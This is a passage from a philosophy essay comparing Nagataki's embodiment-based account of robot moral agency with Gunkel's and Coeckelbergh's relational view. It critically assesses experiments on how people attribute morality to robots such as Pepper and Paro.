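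Gunkel can answer the interpretive objection. He openly uses Levinas's ideas to criticise Levinas's own ethics, which he considers too centred on human beings, so he need not accept the hunger along with the face. But he must then explain in his own terms why a call from something with nothing at stake should oblige anyone, when an alarm clock also interrupts me and prompts me to respond.

Tachibana's reading also counts against the 2018 article, since Liberati and Nagataki detach the face from any particular body. Yet Nagataki has more to gain from it than to lose. Levinas supports the idea that morality depends on a fragile body much better if his "other" is someone who can starve than if it might be a litter robot. However, this supports a claim about moral patients, and Nagataki needs one about moral agents.

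Tachibana's other criticism concerns what Levinas calls the third party, meaning everyone else who has a claim on me. An owner's devotion to a pet robot cannot by itself give the robot moral standing in a society, because other people must recognise that standing too. The owner also has duties to those people. If the robot and a neighbour come into conflict, may the owner restrain one to protect the other? Levinas called such comparisons justice, and scholars disagree about whether he managed to get from the face to justice. Gunkel has a harder task, because he can't assume that both parties are human.

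### Habit, illusion and exclusion

Most critics of the relational view fear that it lets moral standing depend on people's habits and illusions. On this view, enslaved people in a slave society would have little standing because others gave them little. A toy company could also give its product standing by making it lovable. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh list Vincent Müller, Kęstutis Mosakas and Anna Puzio among those who think the relational approach leads to relativism.

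In *The Rights of Machines*, Gunkel accepts the word "relativism" but uses it in the rhetorician Robert Scott's sense, in which people must establish their standards together and keep renewing them. Coeckelbergh instead replies that moral standing created by a community is a social fact, which no individual can change by thinking otherwise, and that a shared language limits what anyone can sensibly say about it. This reply addresses the worry that any view would be acceptable, but not the worry about slavery, which was a stable social fact for centuries.

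Gunkel's use of Levinas provides a better reply. The owner must respond to the enslaved person's appeal whatever custom allows, so an owner who ignores it does wrong even if every neighbour does the same. This explains how a relational view can condemn a whole society. But the appeal creates an obligation because somebody is suffering and wants to be free. The owner would have no such obligation to a loudspeaker playing a recording of the same words.

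Other critics make this point more generally. Henrik Skaug Sætra calls the relational view a camouflaged form of the property view, because how people relate to something depends on what it is like. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to get rid of properties, which still matter as they appear to people within a relation. They add that, for all anyone knows, the property view may be a relational view in disguise. On this account, Paro's fur and cry can matter, but whether Paro feels anything cannot, unless the answer somehow shows in people's dealings with it.

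Sven Nyholm grants that Gunkel is probably right about psychology, since people seldom identify a mind first and then deduce how to treat it. But he still thinks that mental properties help determine which treatment is appropriate. That seems correct. If a man gets out of bed because he hears a cry and finds that it came from a radio, his reaction was reasonable, but he has no obligations to the radio.

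By contrast, Puzio (2024) asks in *Not Relational Enough?* whether philosophers have explored relationships with non-human beings deeply enough, especially with regard to autonomy, agency and responsibility. The complaint is fair about responsibility, because the relational view offers much more guidance on whom to care for than on whom to blame.

Nagataki faces the corresponding objection that his theory may exclude beings unlike us. A conscious system might be spread over a thousand machines and have no skin that could be injured. Gunkel quotes the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who wrote that "human history is the history of exclusion and power", and requiring a body like ours could be another example of that exclusion.

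Nagataki can reply that his conditions concern agency, so people may still owe kindness to a being that does not meet those conditions. The 2018 article ends with the claim that imagination helps people recognise vulnerability even in many kinds of organisms. His project has since taken relations into account too. According to KAKEN's *2021 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, a robot must be more than a tool and must stand in a co-creative relationship with people to be a moral agent.

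This answers the charge of licensing cruelty, but exclusion remains a problem. If only agents count as members of society, a conscious being with a strange body might be protected but have no say in how others treat it. Nagataki could avoid that result by treating likeness only as evidence of an inner world.

### Three cases

The table shows how the two positions apply to Paro, to a humanoid robot with a fragile body, and to a text-only chatbot. "Stated" marks a view the authors express, and "inferred" marks one that follows from their arguments.

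| Case | Nagataki | Coeckelbergh and Gunkel |
|---|---|---|
| Paro as agent | No, because machines do not yet share human vulnerability (stated for machines in general) | No, because nobody expects it to answer for anything (inferred) |
| Paro as patient | People treat it as one (stated), but it probably isn't one, since nothing suggests that it feels (inferred) | It can be one through its place in residents' lives (inferred) |
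| Fragile humanoid as agent | Perhaps, if it also has a rich inner world (stated) | Open: Gunkel asks when it would make sense to blame a robot but does not say (stated) |
| Fragile humanoid as patient | Yes, if it can suffer (inferred) | Yes, if people come to respond to it as another (inferred) |
| Chatbot as agent | No, because it has no body like ours (inferred) | Open: Gunkel objects to ruling out machine responsibilities in advance (stated for AI in general) |
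| Chatbot as patient | Probably not (inferred) | It can be one without a body (stated for AI in general) |

The table simplifies Coeckelbergh's position on agency. Gunkel quotes him warning that robots which follow moral rules without fear, compassion or love would be "psychopathic" and would not be moral agents. That sounds like a property view, but in the same 2010 paper Coeckelbergh argued that robots which appeared to have emotions might be moral enough for practical purposes, because people also rely on appearances with one another.

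The main disagreement shows in a case where two humanoid robots have the same thin artificial skin and both flinch when it tears, but only one feels anything. For Nagataki, only that one could be a moral agent, and presumably only that one could be wronged. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh have no reason to treat the two differently as long as nobody can tell them apart. Treating them alike is sensible for someone who doesn't know which robot feels, but it does not make the two morally equal.

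Applied to the chatbot, the relational view has the advantage of taking seriously how people already respond to machines. Gunkel includes customer service systems among the machines that people first encounter through a relationship. He also cites an experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues in which people hesitated to switch off a robot that begged them not to. The robot's programming was no more sophisticated than a basic chatbot's, so words may be all a machine needs to have a face in Gunkel's sense.

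But it is hard to say which relationship would give a chatbot its standing. One person may confide in a model while another uses the same model to sort invoices. If standing comes from the relationship, the model has standing for the first person but is only a tool for the second. It is also unclear whether the "other" is the model, the character it plays or a single conversation. Deleting the conversation would destroy only the last of these. Coeckelbergh could say that a community must settle these questions by declaration, but the community would still need a reason to choose one answer over another. The most obvious consideration would be whether any of these candidates can be harmed.

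Nagataki reaches a clear conclusion about whether robots can be moral agents, but the conclusion about whether they can be moral patients is weak because it depends on the unproven claim that experience requires a vulnerable body. A system that suffered without a body would be a moral patient by any reasonable standard.

The argument about Sartre applies more easily to AI without a body. Someone who types a secret to a chatbot is exposed even though the chatbot has no eyes, and it may infer things about them that a friend would have missed. Whether or not the chatbot is anyone, the company that runs it may be able to read the conversation.

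## What the experiments with people and robots show

Nagataki's theory includes the psychological claim that people accept another being as a moral agent partly because they can deal with it bodily as they deal with one another. If that is true, people should attribute more morality to a robot that moves well with them than to one that moves badly. In *Philosophy of "mind and Society" through Making Robots with Personality*, the record of the grant under which this work began, Shibata, Miura and colleagues describe a series of experiments designed to test their thesis about moral agency. They believe the results gave it "a certain degree of affirmative answer".

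The team drew on the historian William McNeill, who argued that dance and drill bind groups together. Hashimoto, Konno and colleagues (2018), in *Can Robots be Moral Agents, Have Personality?*, add that people in conversation adopt each other's gestures and fall into step as they walk. The team expected that a person moving in time with an adaptive robot would likewise begin to believe it has an inner world and treat it as a moral agent.

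These experiments measure moral attribution, which is when people judge or treat something as moral, whether or not it is. For example, someone who swears at a printer for jamming before a deadline comes close to blaming it, though the printer has done nothing wrong.

### Turning a handle with Pepper

In the 2017 design, Nagataki and colleagues assigned each of 40 right-handed male students in Japan to one of four conditions. The student and a partner each turned a handle, and the student tried to match the partner's position without speaking. In two conditions the partner was a person, either face to face or back to back with the student. In the other two it was the humanoid robot Pepper, which either took turns leading, in a pattern meant to simulate human movement (the "rich" condition), or did not (the "poor" condition).

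The student then considered a trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pulls a lever that diverts it towards one. The student imagined that the partner had pulled the lever and rated how much moral responsibility the partner bore. Next, the student played two games with ¥1,000. In the dictator game, the student decides how to split the money. In the ultimatum game, the partner can reject the offer, in which case neither gets anything.

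Hashimoto and colleagues explain that in the dictator game, a student who thinks Pepper gets no pleasure from money has no reason to give it any. In the ultimatum game, a partner that cared only about money would accept a single yen, so a student who offers more is treating Pepper as something that might get angry and punish him at its own expense. The team also planned a round in which the partner keeps ¥900 and offers the student ¥100. A student who refuses loses ¥100 to punish Pepper, which suggests that he thinks it can deserve punishment. This refusal and the responsibility rating come closest to measuring what Nagataki means by agency. Giving Pepper money in the dictator game looks more like treating it as a moral patient.

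In 2017 the team predicted that students would treat the rich robot much as they treated a person and would not hold the poor one responsible at all. In 2018 it predicted only that an adaptive Pepper would receive more moral attribution than a random one, but less than a human partner.

The 2017 poster describes the poor robot in two ways, as moving at random and as simply tracking the student, and the difference affects what the experiment can show. Nagataki and colleagues hypothesised that people attribute agency to partners they coordinate with well, or to partners in whom they sense a rich inner world, which shows when the partner resists or unexpectedly takes the lead. A robot that tracks the student coordinates well but never resists, so it should seem more like an agent under the first hypothesis than under the second. A robot that moves at random coordinates badly and seems to have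 no purpose, so under both hypotheses people should attribute less agency to it than to the rich robot. The 2018 version used the random robot, so even if people attributed more agency to the adaptive Pepper, the result could not show which hypothesis was right.

Older evidence from the same circle favours the second. In *Toward constructing robots with intentional agency*, Shibata (2015) reports experiments on joint attention in which a robot seemed more like someone with real intentions of its own when it resisted people than when it cooperated. If that also holds for moral attribution, the team should not have been trying to produce smooth coordination.

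In the project report for 2019, Nagataki and colleagues give the result of the movement study in one sentence, writing that even simple bodily synchrony led people to attribute morality to a machine such as a robot. They don't give the number of participants or the size of the effect, and they don't mention a comparison group. Some people might have blamed Pepper for pulling the lever even if they had never turned a handle with it, and the 2017 design had no group to check this. The researchers followed up the work on synchronised movement in 2021, but their report for that year describes no result from it.

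The planned sample was also small. If the team divided the 40 students evenly, each condition had ten. A comparison between two such groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, the team would have needed about 64 students in each group. Using only young, right-handed men probably made the handle-turning more uniform, but we can learn little from such a sample about elderly women in care homes, who are among the people most likely to live with such robots.

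The experiment also could not show that a robot needs a body like ours, because the team changed how Pepper moved but not its body. A moving dot might have had the same effect. Two members of the 2018 team, Ryo Irie and Takeshi Konno, had already studied people synchronising their movements through circles, so they could have added such a comparison fairly easily. The experiment could not test vulnerability either, since Pepper was plastic in every condition and nothing in the task could hurt it.

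The blame question doesn't test irreplaceability either, because students judge only whether their partner deserves blame, not whether anyone else could bear it instead. A student who answers yes might blame the programmer even more, or think any Pepper would be equally guilty. Asking about a second Pepper with the same program would have tested the thesis much more directly.

Another experiment in the 2019 report is more troubling for Nagataki. The team compared how people move with each other and with a machine, and asked how synchrony and turn-taking affect how human a partner seems. People found it considerably harder to tell human from machine when the machine had learned patterns that imitated human movement. This suggests that a machine without an inner world can learn, from examples, the give and take that Nagataki treats as a sign of one.

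The group also studied conversation. In their report for 2016, Shibata, Nagataki and colleagues describe a program meant to give their Pepper robot, which they named Kaito, its own individuality. Hashimoto lists a 2018 conversation experiment with Pepper on whether people perceive more of a mind in a robot that is logically unpredictable but has reasons for what it says. Such a robot tests Nagataki's idea of otherness better than one that spoke at random would, but Hashimoto gives no result.

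### Stories in place of encounters

During the pandemic the team gave people stories to read online. Nagataki and colleagues report that in the 2020 study, participants who more readily saw an inner world in robots tended to feel uncomfortable about robots making moral judgements. This is a problem for the hope that people will welcome robots into moral life once they recognise an inner world in them. It is less of a problem for the claim about agency, because a choice may disturb people only if somebody seems to be making it. The finding is a correlation, so a third trait, such as a taste for science fiction, might explain both tendencies.

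Laakasuo's work in Finland had broadly similar results. In the research behind *Moral Uncanny Valley* (Laakasuo, 2021), participants read about a person or a robot facing a dilemma like the trolley problem and saw pictures of the decision-maker. According to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality*, they judged the decisions of humanlike robots less ethical than the same decisions made by a person or a traditional-looking robot. Nagataki expects a body similar to ours to help people accept a robot as a moral agent. In this research, a humanlike appearance made people think worse of the robot's choices, although they could still have regarded it as responsible for them.

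The most direct test of Nagataki's conditions came in the following fiscal year, from April 2021 to March 2022. Nagataki and colleagues wrote three conditions for agency into stories: having a body like ours, being irreplaceable, and showing care for what is fragile. People then judged a robot or a human in a moral dilemma. In all four scenarios, they rated the robot the same as the human.

The team counted this as progress, and perhaps a robot that meets the conditions does seem as much a moral agent as a person does. But the conditions may also have had no effect. In the report, the team doesn't explain how the four scenarios relate to the three conditions. If one scenario left out all three, the robot did just as well without them, and if every scenario included at least one, there was no baseline. Hashimoto and colleagues had cited a 2016 paper by Takanori Komatsu whose title says that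 Japanese students apply the same moral norms to humans and robots, so Japanese participants may tend to give equal ratings regardless of the conditions.

Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that two things are equal, since a small or noisy study will often miss a real difference. To show equality, the team would have to decide in advance how small a gap counts as negligible and then show that the true gap is smaller. The report gives neither the number of participants nor the ratings, so it can't support a conclusion of equality. The team next planned to build parts of the stories into face-to-face experiments, which would at least test whether the result holds when people have a robot in front of them.

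Dialogue also seems to affect how people see robots. In the same year the team found that a robot seemed more human to people when its dialogue prompted them to blend concepts, and that such dialogue stimulated creative thinking. A robot can seem human without seeming responsible, but the result still makes it harder to argue that bodily movement has a special role in moral attribution. In 2024 the group studied how dialogue with a large language model changes people's judgement of a robot's choice in a moral dilemma. If words from a system without a body can change such judgements, a theory that explains moral attribution through shared movement is at best incomplete.

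Hashimoto also describes a 2022 experiment in which 27 graduate students, 10 Japanese and 17 Chinese, solved quizzes with a small humanoid robot called NAO. The hypothesis was that different styles of sharing with the robot, such as sharing feelings or things, would change how irreplaceable it seemed. Whatever the outcome, this kind of irreplaceability differs from Nagataki's. A child may find a worn teddy bear irreplaceable and refuse an identical new one, even though the bear has no responsibilities that someone else could take over.

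### Concern for robots as patients

Studies from outside the group have looked more closely at robots as moral patients. In *Preliminary Investigation of Moral Expansiveness for Robots* (2019), 25 students in Japan met a robot that either did or did not behave in a relational way, and then learned that it had been disposed of. Students who expected more rapport with the robot were more inclined to attribute mental states to it and to see it as a social and moral other. Among those who expected little rapport, relational behaviour made the robot seem more of a social other, but the paper reports no similar increase in seeing it as a moral other.

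These findings suggest that people's expectations matter at least as much as what the robot does, but they are fragile. Dividing 25 people by both expectation and type of robot leaves about six in each group. The students also came with their own expectations rather than being assigned them, so those who expected rapport may simply be more generous towards machines in general.

In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, Banks (2021) ran an online survey with a much larger and more varied sample of 442 US residents, who roughly matched the population in age, sex, race and political outlook. Each participant watched a video of one of three robots, which looked like a person, a spider or a plain machine but spoke the same words in the same voice. The participant then wrote stories about how people might treat such a robot well or badly in matters such as care, fairness, loyalty and liberty.

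Participants had no trouble imagining robots being treated morally or immorally. They wrote about robots that others recognised as persons or worshipped as gods, and about robots whose bodies or software others damaged. Even the kind treatment often had a utilitarian side, much as someone looks after a car to keep it running. Banks suggests that a robot may seem like a moral patient when people play down the boundary between humans and machines, and less like one when they insist on it. But participants were told to write about moral and immoral treatment, so their stories show what people can imagine when asked, not how many would worry about a robot unprompted.

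Banks also makes two points that bear on Nagataki's experiments. First, in earlier studies, changing a robot's behaviour did not reliably change people's reactions, because how people perceived the behaviour mattered more than its form. That could explain why carefully designed robots and stories sometimes make no difference. Second, Banks draws on moral typecasting theory, which holds that the more one party in an exchange looks like the agent, the more the other looks like the patient. If so, a robot that people see mainly as fragile may seem less blameworthy. Nagataki wants one being to be both vulnerable and responsible, but a designer who makes a robot's vulnerability obvious may make it seem less responsible.

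### What an attribution is evidence of

Banks distinguishes whether a robot can be a moral patient, whether it ought to count as one, and whether people perceive it as one. The same distinctions apply to agency. Nagataki's experiments concern perception. They can show which movements, words or stories make people more inclined to blame a robot, but not that Pepper has an inner world. On Nagataki's theory, a robot without an inner world has no responsibility of its own, even if many students blame it.

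People are fairly reliable at attributing feelings to each other because they share a biology. A robot lacks that biology, and if it has learned to move like a person, that is because someone trained it on human movements. Asking more students would make the average rating more precise, but it wouldn't make the rating better evidence that the robot feels anything.

A relational theorist can give the data more weight than Nagataki can. Inohara (2022), in *ロボットの道徳的地位をめぐる近年の議論* ("Recent debates on the moral status of robots"), explains that the relational approach avoids the unpromising search for whether robots are sentient or conscious. On that approach, observing how people treat a robot is a way of studying moral standing itself. Shibata, a co-author of many of these experiments, can also give the data more weight, because Shibata requires only that people regard a robot as having a first-person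 perspective.

Even so, the students met the robot only once and spent a few minutes turning handles, so their ratings are weak evidence about the shared language and practice that matter to Coeckelbergh. None of Pepper's tasks made the kind of demand on the student that matters to Gunkel. Both would learn much more from a year-long study of a care home that recorded whom residents and staff blamed when something went wrong.

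It would also be useful to people who reject the relational view. In the nursing home case with the broken wrist, relatives who had seen the robot move gracefully with the residents might be more willing to blame it, even if it felt nothing. The manufacturer would then have a financial reason to make robots that people are more willing to blame.
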